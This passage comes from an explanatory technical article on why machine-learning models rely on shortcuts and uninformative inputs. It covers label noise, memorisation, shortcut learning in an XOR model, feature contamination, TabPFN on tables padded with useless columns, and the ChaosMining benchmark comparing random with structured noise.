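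Her choice was still reasonable. Compared with using the core feature alone, adding the shortcut improves the result by 0.36 when it works and worsens it by 0.43 when it fails, so it helps on average if the chance of failure is below about 45%. With the strong core feature, the shortcut improves the result by only 0.03 and worsens it by 0.08, so the chance of failure has to be below 30% for it to help. A weak signal therefore increases both the benefit of the shortcut when it works and the harm when it fails.

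### Noise in the label, and limited data

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) puts the noise in the label instead. The label is the core feature plus noise of variance σ², and the shortcut is the label plus noise of variance 1. The weights that best predict the label are 1/(1 + σ²) on the core feature and σ²/(1 + σ²) on the shortcut. At σ² = 10, the shortcut's weight is 0.91. *Freeze then Train* (Ye et al., 2022) derives the general version, in which the split depends only on the ratio between the two noise variances, not on how much the core feature varies.

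This works only because the shortcut copies the recorded label, errors included. Suppose a doctor misreads some X-rays, and staff then mark the file of every patient the doctor diagnosed with pneumonia. The mark helps predict the recorded diagnosis even for someone who knows the patient's true condition. If staff instead marked files by the true condition, the mark would add nothing to a core feature that already showed that condition, so the mark's ideal weight would be zero however many diagnoses were wrong.

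Limited data can justify some reliance even then. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, study a linear model whose input includes the whole core feature, with a label that depends only on that feature and noise. Least squares gives the shortcut no systematic weight, but ridge regression does. For example, if the core feature and the shortcut each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature, ridge with a penalty of 0.1 and unlimited data gives the core feature a weight of 0.73 and the shortcut 0.23. Because the two features mostly move together, the penalty barely affects the weight on their sum, but it halves the weight on their difference, which varies little. The model can learn which of the two matters only from that difference.

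A penalty only helps when data are limited. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty that works best on data like the training data lies in a range where strengthening it increases reliance on the shortcut. The best penalty is usually stronger when labels are noisier, which is another way a weak signal shifts weight to a shortcut.

### How label noise changes what a large network memorises

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show that a network's ability to memorise noise can lead it to rely on a shortcut even when the shortcut's ideal weight is zero. They analyse a linear classifier with more inputs than training examples. Its core features determine the true label, its shortcut agrees with the true label in a fraction γ of examples, and thousands of uninformative inputs allow it to memorise the rest. They randomly flip each label with probability η.

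Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. A classifier that uses the core features has to memorise only the examples whose labels were flipped, while one that uses the shortcut has to memorise every example where the shortcut disagrees with the recorded label.

| Labels flipped | Memorised with the core features | Memorised with the shortcut | Difference |
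|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 250 | 300 | 50 |
| 40% | 400 | 420 | 20 |

The difference is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) for n examples. It shrinks as η grows because some flips turn exceptions to the shortcut into examples that fit it.

Of all the solutions that fit the data, gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. Memorising an example takes extra weight. Qiao and Low assume that the core rule is more complicated than the shortcut, so using the core features also takes extra weight. The network therefore relies on the core features only if they reduce the weight needed for memorisation by more than they add. Label noise makes this reduction smaller, and more data makes it larger.

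Qiao and Low checked this in a simulation with 1,000 examples, 3,000 uninformative inputs and a shortcut that was right 99% of the time. Without label noise, the classifier was almost perfect even on the exceptions, where the shortcut was wrong. As they flipped more labels, its error on the exceptions rose much faster than its error elsewhere, and more data reduced both errors. The theorem compares two pure strategies, whereas a trained classifier mixes them. Even so, the simulated classifier did move towards the shortcut.

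The same trade-off can arise without flipped labels. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations in which the shortcut matched the label in 90% of 3,000 examples and the core feature was much noisier than the shortcut. The exceptions, where the shortcut and label disagreed, were given extra weight in training so that both groups counted equally, which removes the statistical reason to use the shortcut. The best small model still had 28.5% error on its worst group. Very large models had about 55%, because they could fit the exceptions by memorising them. Large models did worse than small ones only when the core feature was at least about as noisy as the shortcut.

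### Why resisting label noise helped little on real data

Some training methods limit memorisation. Arjovsky and colleagues propose invariant risk minimization (IRM), which uses training data from several *environments*, such as different hospitals, and penalises a model if rescaling its outputs would improve its fit in any one of them. Qiao and Low show that a strong penalty reverses the training step once the model becomes too confident about an example, which makes wrong labels hard to memorise. A related method, V-REx, behaves similarly.

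On handwritten digits whose colour was the shortcut, both methods clearly beat ordinary training when label noise was substantial. Qiao and Low then used two standard photograph collections. In Waterbirds, water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. In CelebA, the label is whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender. They made two versions of each, flipped 10% of the training labels, and measured accuracy on the worst group.

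Label noise lowered scores considerably, from 81.5% to 64.6% for ordinary training on one version of Waterbirds. IRM scored below ordinary training in all four noisy comparisons, while V-REx did better in two and worse in two. On four other image collections, which test whether a model copes with new styles or locations, the two methods rarely matched ordinary training.

Qiao and Low suggest several reasons. Their networks had already been trained on a large image collection, so they needed fewer training steps and memorised less. The shortcut may also be no easier to learn than the core feature, since gender isn't obviously simpler to recognise than hair colour. And in the more realistic versions, the strength of the shortcut differed by less than two percentage points between environments, compared with ten for the coloured digits, which gave the methods little variation to use. These explanations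 are plausible, but the experiments don't distinguish between them. The results give much stronger evidence that label noise does harm on real images than that these methods prevent it.

### A simple shortcut beside a harder signal

A network can also come to rely on a shortcut because it learns the shortcut first. Tyler LaBonte and Vidya Muthukumar analyse an extreme case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. Each input consists of d numbers that are +1 or −1. The label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so a weighted sum of the two can't either. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random.

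The labels have no noise, so an ideal statistician would use the first two numbers, ignore the third and never be wrong. Any reliance on the shortcut therefore comes from training. The signal is weak only in that few inputs carry it and it is hard to learn.

The network has two layers, small random starting weights and ReLU neurons. Training goes through three phases:

1. *Alignment* (phase Ia) is very short. Each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the neuron's vote, so the neuron now votes for the class that the shortcut indicates.
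2. *Rapid growth* (phase Ib) follows. The weight on the shortcut grows exponentially. The weights on the XOR pattern can grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d, so they fall far behind. By the end, the shortcut alone decides nearly every prediction.
3. *Suppression* (phase II) takes up most of the training. Each example changes the weights in proportion to how wrong the network is about it. The network already gets most examples right through the shortcut, so they no longer teach it much about XOR. The shortcut also largely determines which neurons are active, which further weakens the push towards XOR.

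The exceptions still produce large errors, but they are too rare to reverse this. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, as d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

The proof requires λ to be small compared with 1/log d. In simulations with a larger share of exceptions, the shortcut weights grew, shrank again and left room for XOR. Some neurons then specialised in XOR and others kept the shortcut. A simplified calculation for a single neuron gives the growth rate of the XOR weights once the shortcut has settled:

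2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ).

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. If a network is trained for a fixed time, training may therefore end before it learns a signal that it would have learned with more time.

### Shortcuts as the top eigenfunctions of a kernel

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) explains the order of learning more generally. The *neural tangent kernel*, or NTK, measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In an infinitely wide network, it stays fixed throughout training. An *eigenfunction* of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the data that the kernel only rescales, and the scale factor is its *eigenvalue*. If the network minimises squared error, the error along each eigenfunction shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to the eigenvalue,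 so a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time to learn.

Lim and colleagues study linear networks on data that form clusters. In the example of cows and camels, cows on grass and camels on sand would be large clusters, and cows on sand and camels on grass would be small ones. The patterns associated with large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

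This affects the final model as well as the speed. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster's direction ends up with size

π/(σ² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the variance within clusters. Compare a cluster containing 45% of the data with one containing 5%. With σ² = 0.01, their weights are 0.98 and 0.83. With σ² = 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05, so noise raises the ratio between them from about 1.2 to 6.5.

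These final weights form the best linear rule for the training distribution. Gradient descent determines only the order of learning. Penalising very confident outputs, a remedy that others have proposed, doesn't remove the imbalance in this model because the best linear rule is itself imbalanced.

Lim and colleagues studied a deep network, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds and CelebA. The shortcut labels matched the top eigenfunctions better than the true labels did, meaning they had higher availability. But the researchers had chosen those shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, which makes the match less surprising.

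### Feature contamination

Networks can also learn to depend on features that don't predict the label even in the training data. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a two-layer ReLU network, in a setting where core features determine the label perfectly and background features are independent of it.

Suppose the photographs of cows and camels are equally bright on average. During training, many neurons come to respond almost only to one class. If a neuron is active for cows, each cow picture increases its weights on everything in the picture, including the brightness. Camel pictures would cancel the increase in the brightness weight, but the neuron is inactive for them, so they don't change it. The neuron ends up responding to brightness as well as the cow's shape.

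This does little harm while the pictures are bright. In dark pictures, the neuron's input falls and may drop below zero. The neuron then outputs zero, and the network loses information about the cow's shape as well as the brightness. Zhang and colleagues prove that the error on data like the training data approaches zero while the error on shifted data stays high. In a linear network, every neuron responds to both classes, so the two pushes cancel and the problem disappears.

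Brightness carries no information about the label here, so it isn't a shortcut, and making both classes equally common on each background can't help. Relying on brightness also differs from memorising noise, because the proof uses fresh examples at every step and more data doesn't prevent the reliance. This reliance doesn't require a weak signal.

How much feature contamination matters in deep networks is less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained new image networks to reproduce the internal representations of existing ones that cope well with unfamiliar images. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar images, but on variants of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. Zhang and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain the remaining gap, because any shortcut in the original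 representations should affect both the originals and the copies. They also found that individual neurons in the copies responded mainly to a few classes, as feature contamination requires, but this doesn't show that contamination caused the remaining gap.

### Which remedies can address which cause

Better training can't help in the statistician's example, because even a perfectly trained network would put a weight of 0.11 on the core feature and 0.44 on the shortcut. More data of the same kind would only estimate those weights more precisely. There are two ways to change them. One is to measure the core feature better. Averaging 16 independent measurements would reduce s from 4 to 0.25 and the shortcut's weight from 0.44 to 0.17. The other is to add information about which feature's link to the label will last. IRM tries to get this information from differences between environments. *GRIT*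 (2025) uses pairs of examples that differ in the irrelevant feature but should get the same prediction, and removes the directions in which they differ. Any method that removes the shortcut completely also loses its benefit where it still works, which in the example raises the error from 0.44 to 0.80.

Changes to training can help when the shortcut's ideal weight is zero, as in the XOR model. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) proposes larger training steps for tasks where the core feature is perfectly informative but harder to learn. Li and colleagues found that smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced the bias towards colour in their digit experiments. More data reduces the effects of memorisation and ridge penalties. Sagawa and colleagues got better results by discarding examples from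 the common groups than by giving the exceptions more weight, because a large model can memorise a few heavily weighted exceptions. Discarding examples also breaks the correlation in the training data, so it addresses the rational part of the reliance on the shortcut too.

*Last-layer retraining* keeps the features a network has learned and refits only its final layer, on a small dataset where the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This can correct the weights only if the network has learned the core feature, which is plausible in the XOR model when exceptions are common and some neurons specialise in the signal, but not in the extreme case. Ye and colleagues prove that, for two-layer linear networks, retraining works well when the label noise is much smaller than the noise in the shortcut, and can fail badly when the label noise is much larger.

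They tested this on Waterbirds by flipping labels while keeping the background's agreement with the recorded label at 95%. With no flips, training on Waterbirds before refitting the last layer improved accuracy on the worst group by 1.8 percentage points over refitting only the last layer of the starting network. With 10% of labels flipped, the same training reduced it by 5.5 points. Their remedy is to fix some of the features without using the labels and train only the rest. At 10% flips, this gave 92.4%, against 87.6% for ordinary training. Two methods that concentrate on misclassified or high-error examples fell to about 78%, probably because many of those examples had wrong labels.

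Feature contamination needs a different remedy, because nothing in the labels indicates that the background feature matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest restricting training to directions that contain only core features, but finding those directions is an open problem. They also conjecture that training first on very diverse data leaves the background features in the network but keeps them separate from the core ones, so that a change in brightness no longer stops the network from responding to a cow.

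## Experiments that add uninformative columns to tables

To test the theory on tables, researchers add columns of random numbers to data whose useful columns they know. They then train a model on the wider table and measure how its accuracy and its use of each column change. Any weight the model gives the added columns is a mistake because they are uninformative, but these experiments provide no evidence about shortcuts.

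### Trees and networks in 2022

A decision tree makes a prediction by testing one column at a time, such as whether age is above 50. At each step, the training algorithm picks the column and cut-off that best separate the labels, so a useless column enters the tree only if, by chance, it separates them better than the useful columns do. Practitioners usually combine hundreds of trees. A random forest averages their predictions, while in gradient boosting each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

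In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared ensembles of decision trees with four kinds of neural network on 45 real tables, using up to 10,000 training rows and about 400 random settings per model. The tree ensembles performed better however long the search for good settings lasted. To find out why, they altered the tables that had numerical columns and a yes-or-no label.

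They first ranked the columns by importance and removed the least important. Boosted trees lost little accuracy until more than half the columns were gone. Trees trained on only the removed columns did poorly, which suggests that most of those columns were uninformative rather than duplicates of better ones.

Removing uninformative columns narrowed the performance gap between tree-based models and a ResNet, while adding columns of Gaussian noise widened it. The ResNet here is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain fully connected network, with extra connections that skip layers. The FT-Transformer, a network that processes each column separately before combining them, suffered less than the MLPs, so the effect depends on the network's architecture as well as on whether the model is a tree or a network.

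Rotating the tables supported this explanation. The ResNet's accuracy stayed the same, as expected for a rotation-invariant model, while every other model got worse. The ranking reversed, with neural networks scoring above tree-based models and the ResNet above the FT-Transformer. When Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the less important half of the columns before rotating, the other models lost less accuracy.

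Uninformative columns explain only part of the trees' advantage over neural networks. Smoothing the training labels markedly reduced the trees' accuracy but barely affected the networks', so the trees also benefited from fitting irregular patterns.

The selection of tables also limits what we can learn from the study about weak signals. Every table had at least ten rows per column. The researchers dropped a table as too easy if a simple linear model scored within 5% of both a standard network and boosted trees. That rule also tends to exclude tables whose labels are nearly unpredictable. If the best attainable accuracy is 52%, all three models score between about 50% and 52%, so the table is dropped.

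### The comparison in 2026

Neural networks have since overtaken trees on standard benchmarks. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's newest model, whose developers now include Grinsztajn, ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a regularly updated benchmark of 51 tables. The top ten are all either pretrained table models with default settings or automated systems that tune and combine many models. The best model outside the pretrained group is also a neural network, a tuned MLP, and TabPFN-3.5 beats it on 96% of the data splits.

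TabPFN's limits on table size have also risen quickly, from 1,000 rows and 100 columns in the first version to 10,000 rows and 500 columns in version 2 and a million rows and 6,000 columns in version 3.5.

*Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) assembled 142 tables and analysed those with more than 100 columns separately. Earlier pretrained models fell behind tuned conventional ones on wide tables. For version 3.5, Prior Labs made the wide tables in its pretraining data more realistic, and the model now leads on wide tables with up to 100,000 rows. Tuned MLPs still lead on tables with more rows. These rankings can't isolate the effect of adding useless columns, because real wide tables differ from narrow ones in many other ways too.

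### How TabPFN learns to discount columns

TabPFN is a transformer, a network whose layers use *attention*: each part of the input collects information from the other parts, with weights that depend on their content. Its developers train it on invented tables:

1. A generator draws a random graph of causes and effects and computes each variable from its causes plus noise. Some variables become columns and one becomes the label.
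2. The network receives most of the rows with their labels and has to predict the labels of the others.
3. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the correct labels more probable.

According to Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?*, TabPFN version 2 was trained on about 130 million such tables. After that, its weights stay fixed. When a user supplies a real table, the network takes the training rows as context and predicts the new rows in a single pass.

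The best possible strategy for this training is Bayesian. For training rows D and a new row x, it predicts

p(y | x, D) = sum over all processes π of p(y | x, π) × p(π | D),

where π stands for a way in which the generator could have produced the table. The network learns to approximate this average. If many of the invented tables contain columns with no link to the label, a network that trusts chance correlations in the context rows will predict the other rows badly, so training pushes it to discount them.

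Knowing that most columns are useless can help a lot when a table has enough rows, but it can't make up for having too few. Take the earlier table with 5,000 rows, 100 useless columns and one useful column that explains 1% of the label's variance. Suppose a statistician knows that exactly one column matters and that its weight is 0.1. An estimated weight of 0.1 is then tens of billions of times more likely for the useful column than for a useless one. An estimate of 0.04, about the largest that chance produces here, is about 150 times more likely for a useless one. She can therefore put nearly all the weight on the right column, which ridge regression can't do. With 500 rows, an estimate of 0.1 is only 12 times more likely for the useful column, and at least one of the 100 useless columns will typically look just as good.

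Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2022) found in *TabPFN* that adding uninformative columns hurt the performance of both the first version of TabPFN and MLPs, while LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting, performed about the same. They suggested including more such columns in the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN.

### Up to 510 useless columns beside two strong ones

Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, ran the most direct test of version 2. Working at TD Bank in Toronto, they generated tables with a yes-or-no label and two informative columns. With 1,500 training rows and six random columns, the AUC on new data was 0.974. They then varied one thing at a time:

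| What they varied | Table size | AUC | Attention to the two informative columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total columns, by adding random ones | 1,500 rows, 4 to 512 columns | High and stable | Always the top two |
| Correlated columns, from 1 to 128 | 512 columns | High and stable | Sometimes not the top two |
| Training rows | 1,500 to 12,000 rows, 8 columns | High and stable | Stayed at the top |
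| Wrong labels, from 0% to 35% | 6,000 rows, 16 columns | No decline | Stayed at the top |

Adding random columns could reduce the informative columns' share of total attention, because more columns shared it. But each informative column still received far more attention than the average random column. Attention also never became uniform. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, which is zero when all columns receive equal attention, stayed above 0.2 in this test and above 1 in the tests with more rows and with wrong labels.

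The correlated columns were nonlinear transformations of the two informative ones, so they were also informative. When eight were added, one of the original columns dropped out of the top two under SHAP, an attribution method that scores how much each input contributed to a prediction. The AUC did not change because the correlated columns carried much the same information as the originals. Such a model could still fail later if a correlated column stopped tracking the original. Attention and attribution scores are imperfect guides to reliance, but the stable AUC shows directly that the extra columns did little harm.

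However, the useful columns were very strong. If the two classes form equally large, bell-shaped clusters, an AUC of 0.974 corresponds to a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations between their centres. With 1,500 rows, the largest chance gap among 510 random columns is typically about 0.17 standard deviations, so comparing the class averages column by column would be enough to find the useful columns. At an AUC of 0.54, the real gap would be about 0.14, smaller than the largest chance gap.

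The test with wrong labels is easier than it sounds. Flipping 35% of the labels leaves a fairly weak signal, capping the R² for the recorded labels at about 0.09. But with 375 rows for every column, even least squares would lose only about 3% of that signal on a linear problem. The AUC could stay high because the test labels were clean. If 35% of the test labels had also been flipped, even perfect predictions would have scored only about 0.65.

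Hu and Ghelichi therefore provide good evidence that version 2 can ignore hundreds of useless columns when the useful ones are strong, but little evidence about labels that are barely predictable. They report no other model's results on the same tables, so it's unclear how unusual this robustness is. They suggest that it comes from pretraining, since the developers of version 2 deliberately included uninformative columns in the invented tables used for pretraining. They note that testing this would require pretraining similar models on different kinds of invented tables.

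### Weaker signals

Zhang, Tan and colleagues come closer to the weak-signal case. They tested version 2 on tables with 50 or 500 rows and 100 columns. Between 1 and 30 of the columns had a weight of 1, and the rest had no effect. The signal-to-noise ratio of the labels ranged from 0.05 to 6, so the highest achievable R² ranged from 0.05 to 0.86. They compared version 2 with the lasso and two related methods, SCAD and MCP, which shrink large weights less than the lasso does. These three methods had the advantage of 1,000 extra rows for tuning.

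TabPFN tended to beat the lasso when ten or fewer columns mattered, and its lead grew with more rows and less noise. It tended to beat SCAD and MCP when five or more columns mattered, especially with few rows and a lot of noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, a perfect model's squared error is only 5% below that of a constant guess, so ratios of total error are a poor measure of how much of the signal a model found.

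The researchers also estimated the weight TabPFN gave each column by fitting a linear model to its predictions. The table below gives the typical size of the weight on a useless column with 500 rows and an SNR of 1.22. The least-squares figures come from the formula for added error, and the others from the paper's bias and variance results.

| Useful columns out of 100 | Least squares | TabPFN | Lasso | SCAD |
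|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The tables behind these figures all have the same attainable R², about 0.55, but differ in how many columns share the signal. The variance explained by each useful column falls from 55% when there is only one to less than 2% when there are 30. As the signal is spread over more columns, TabPFN puts more weight on useless ones, though still much less than least squares does. The strength of each useful column is therefore a better indicator of the risk of relying on useless columns than the overall SNR is.

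At an SNR of 0.05 with 500 rows, a single useful column has a weight about five standard errors from zero, so a good method can find it. If ten columns share that signal equally, each has a weight only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, while the largest of the 90 useless weights is usually around 2.7 standard errors from zero.

Wrong labels did more damage in their tests than in Hu and Ghelichi's. On two problems with five columns each, TabPFN nearly matched the best possible classifier when 30% of labels were flipped and it had at least 5,000 rows. With 40% flipped, it did noticeably worse than with 30% when the training set was small.

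Version 2 of TabPFN becomes unreliable when the data gets harder in several ways at once. In *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, Hu and Ghelichi (2026) generated points on circles, knots and other shapes, with a known probability for each label. They simultaneously increased the noise in the coordinates, the distortion of the shape and the number of useless columns (from 0 to 200). For a distorted circle with 6,667 training rows, TabPFN did not predict the more probable label in 1.5% of cases at the three easiest levels and 22.3% at the three hardest. The average gap between its confidence and the true probability rose from 0.022 to 0.244. Fine-tuning (further training on the task) brought no significant improvement.

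These figures don't measure how much the useless columns hurt performance. The true probabilities depend on each point's position before the noise was added, so even an ideal model would have done worse at the hard levels.

Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, found TabPFN v2 less robust than tree-based models when columns were missing at test time or when the relation between inputs and label changed. They recommend it mainly for small tables with balanced classes and for cases where only the input distribution shifts. Their study didn't add uninformative columns, but it shows that ignoring noise doesn't guarantee that a model will cope with other changes in the data.

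### What decides whether useless columns hurt

A method that gives some weight to every column needs many rows per column, and more when the signal is weak. The largest table in the first Hu and Ghelichi study had 1,500 rows and 512 columns. By the earlier formula, least squares on a linear problem of that size would have an average R² of about 0.24 if the signal explained half of the label's variance, and about −0.50 if it explained 1%.

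A method that can select individual columns is much less sensitive to the number of useless ones. With 1,500 rows and 510 useless columns, a useful column has to explain more than about 0.7% of the label's variance to stand out from the largest chance correlation. Doubling the number of useless columns raises this threshold only to about 0.8%, while doubling the number of rows instead halves it.

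Architecture matters most when rows are scarce but the useful columns are strong enough to stand out from the useless ones. Trees and networks that process columns separately can then pick out the useful columns more easily than a plain MLP can. If each useful column is too weak to stand out, no architecture can reliably tell it from a useless one using the training rows alone.

Pretraining adds information from outside the table, which helps only if the table resembles the invented ones used in pretraining. When Zhang, Tan and colleagues gave all 100 columns a weight of 1, version 2 did substantially worse than least squares, and adding rows didn't help. They suspect that such tables were rare in its pretraining data, which are not public. A model pretrained mostly on tables with a few useful columns may underuse real signal that is spread evenly over many.

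## Experiments that compare random with structured noise

The useless columns in the table experiments were mostly independent random numbers. In images and sound, irrelevant content usually has patterns, such as furniture behind a cat or birdsong behind a voice. These patterns might be easier for a network to ignore than random noise because they are regular, or harder because they can look like part of the signal. Shi and colleagues compare the two directly in their benchmark, *ChaosMining*. All of its noise consists of uninformative inputs, and its SNR is low because few inputs are useful.

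### Formulas with 100 useless columns

The simplest task used 15 formulas, from a² and sin(a) to a long expression with ten variables. For each formula, Shi and colleagues generated 10,000 rows of random inputs, computed the target and added 100 random columns. Their standard network had three layers of 100 neurons and trained for 1,000 passes on four fifths of the rows.

The next experiments varied one setting at a time. Predictions improved with fewer noise columns, less label noise and more rows. They also improved with more layers, a higher learning rate and more dropout (switching off random neurons during training). Wider layers made predictions worse.

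Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra neurons memorise the noise columns. That is plausible, since the standard network's first layer alone has over 10,000 weights for 8,000 training rows. Dropout, which makes memorising harder, also helped. But every network trained for the same 1,000 passes, and the wider networks might have done no worse if training had stopped when the error on held-out rows began to rise.

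### Small pictures on large backgrounds

For the image task, Shi and colleagues placed small pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes such as frogs and ships, on backgrounds of either noise or flowers. They put each picture either in the centre of the background or at a random place. They trained eight architectures from scratch on 50,000 images for each of the four combinations and tested them on 10,000 others.

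With the picture in the centre, the convolutional network ResNet-50 scored 83.2% with random noise and 87.7% with flowers. It made about a quarter fewer errors with flowers, and the gap is roughly nine times its standard error from the choice of test images. Most of the other networks that learned the task also did better with flowers. Shi and colleagues call this surprising. A simple argument predicts that noise should do less harm than flowers, since random pixels rarely look like part of a frog and largely cancel out when a network averages over an area.

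There were exceptions. When the picture was in a random position, both vision transformers did worse with flowers than with random noise. AlexNet and VGG-13, two older convolutional networks, never did better than guessing, probably because they lack connections that skip layers.

The networks did better when the picture stayed in the centre, and the transformers benefited most. A vision transformer first cuts the image into square patches. With 32-pixel patches, a centred picture fills exactly one patch, but a randomly placed one usually overlaps four, and three quarters of their combined area is background. With 16-pixel patches, at least one patch always lies entirely inside the picture. This may explain why the 32-pixel version did better than the 16-pixel one at fixed places and worse at random ones. The two networks also differ in size, so patch size may not be the only reason.

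Patches may also explain why the transformers did worse with flowers when the picture moved. The transformers then have to identify which patches belong to the picture, and a patch of petals looks more like part of a CIFAR photograph than a patch of static does. Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### One speech channel among ten

Each sound example has ten one-second channels. The first channel contains one of 35 spoken words, and the other nine contain either Gaussian noise or recordings of rainforest animals. Again, the networks generally did better with structured noise. Only the plain recurrent network, which processes the sound step by step, did worse with the rainforest recordings. A temporal convolutional network, which slides filters along the recording, did best overall.

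When Shi and colleagues put the speech in a random channel, no model learned the task with either kind of noise. Their models all begin with a convolution that has separate weights for each channel. If the speech is always in the first channel, training only has to shrink the weights on the other nine, but this doesn't work if the speech changes channels. In this task, keeping the speech in one channel mattered much more than the type of noise.

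### Do plain gradients find the useful inputs?

Shi and colleagues built the benchmark mainly to test attribution methods, and they compared four:

- *Saliency* is the gradient of the output with respect to each input, or how fast the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- *Integrated gradients* averages that gradient along a straight path from a baseline (here, all zeros) to the actual input, then multiplies by the distance travelled.
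- *DeepLift* traces the difference between the actual output and the baseline output back through the layers.
- *Feature ablation* sets an input to zero and records how much the output changes.

On the formulas, saliency ranked more of the truly useful columns at the top than any other method did. One likely reason is that its scores don't shrink when an input is near zero. Suppose a network has learned a² but also gives a noise column a weight of 0.01. For a row where a is 0.05 and the noise value is 1, ablation scores a at 0.0025 and the noise at 0.01, so it wrongly ranks the noise higher. Saliency scores them 0.1 and 0.01, which puts a first. But when Shi and colleagues compared the scores with exact values computed from the formulas, integrated gradients came closest and saliency was the least accurate of the three methods they checked.

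On images, Shi and colleagues took the highest-scoring pixels, as many as the small picture has, and drew the smallest rectangle around them. They then divided the overlap between this rectangle and the picture's true location by the total area the two cover. Scattered pixels can lower this measure sharply. If a method marks the centred picture perfectly except for one stray pixel in a corner of the image, the result falls from 1 to about 0.06. They smoothed the maps first, which reduces the problem.

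Saliency usually performed best here too, and all four methods did better with flowers than with random noise. But ablation beat saliency when the picture was in the centre of a flower photograph. Shi and colleagues suggest that removing whole patches suits structured backgrounds. The test also happened to favour ablation, because ablation removed squares from a 7-by-7 grid and the centred picture exactly fills the middle square. For a randomly placed picture, the best single square would score only about 0.4 on average.

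Shi and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are enough for selecting features. Their results support this for the formulas, but less so for customer data from the bank Santander, which has 369 columns. On that data, they repeatedly trained a network and dropped the half of the columns with the lowest scores, until about three were left. They report that ablation, integrated gradients and DeepLift consistently beat conventional models, but they don't include saliency, the plain-gradient method, in that list.

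A more basic problem is that the benchmark marks the inputs that determine the label, which may differ from the inputs the network uses. If a badly trained network relies on noise, an attribution method that correctly shows this gets a low score. Shi and colleagues found that attribution methods scored higher on more accurate networks, which could mean that the methods work better on those networks or that those networks use less noise.

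### Why flowers might do less harm than static

The flowers don't help predict the label, so the difference must come from the backgrounds themselves or from how the networks learned to handle them.

One possibility is that the random noise was stronger. Shi and colleagues report no attempt to give the two backgrounds the same power (the average squared deviation of the pixels from their mean). They also describe the Gaussian values as having a variance of 1 in the main text, but a variance of 0.33, with values cut off at −1 and 1, in the appendix on formulas. For the sound task, they scaled every channel to the same range, but this doesn't equalise power, because a recording with one short, loud call can have much less power than a steady hiss with the same peak.

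Random noise and photographic backgrounds would differ in fine detail even if their total power were equal. In random pixel noise, about three quarters of the power is in the finest octave, meaning patterns that repeat every two to four pixels. Natural photographs have roughly equal power in each octave, so in an image of this size only about a seventh is in the finest one. The noise would therefore have about five times as much power at that scale, which could matter to networks whose first filters cover only a few pixels.

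Memorisation is another possible explanation. Each noise background appears behind only one training picture and stays the same throughout training, so a network can use it to memorise that picture's label. The standard training split of the flower collection has only 1,020 photographs, so each appears behind about 49 pictures with various labels and is much less useful for memorising any one picture's label. Reusing 1,020 noise backgrounds in the same way, or drawing new noise on every pass, would test this easily.

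Shi and colleagues offer a different explanation, that networks encode and recognise structured data more easily. They didn't test it, and their experiments don't separate it from the others. A test could scramble the flower photographs so that they keep their power at every spatial frequency but lose their petals and edges. If the scrambled photographs did as little harm as the originals, recognisable objects would not explain why the originals do so little harm.

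Accuracy also measures reliance only roughly. If a network gives the same picture different answers on two backgrounds, at least one answer is wrong. ResNet-50's answers can therefore differ for at most about 25% of pictures when one random flower background replaces another, and for at most 34% with noise backgrounds. The true figures could be much lower, because some pictures may be hard to classify on any background, and the benchmark has no plain-background condition to show how many. Swapping only the background of each picture and counting how often the answer changes would measure reliance directly.

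### Noise that a network hasn't seen before

In *ChaosMining*, the training and test images have the same kind of noise. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, had already shown how much this match matters. They trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, and each version was trained on a different distortion. The distortions included *uniform noise*, which adds a random number to every pixel, and *salt-and-pepper noise*, which turns random pixels black or white.

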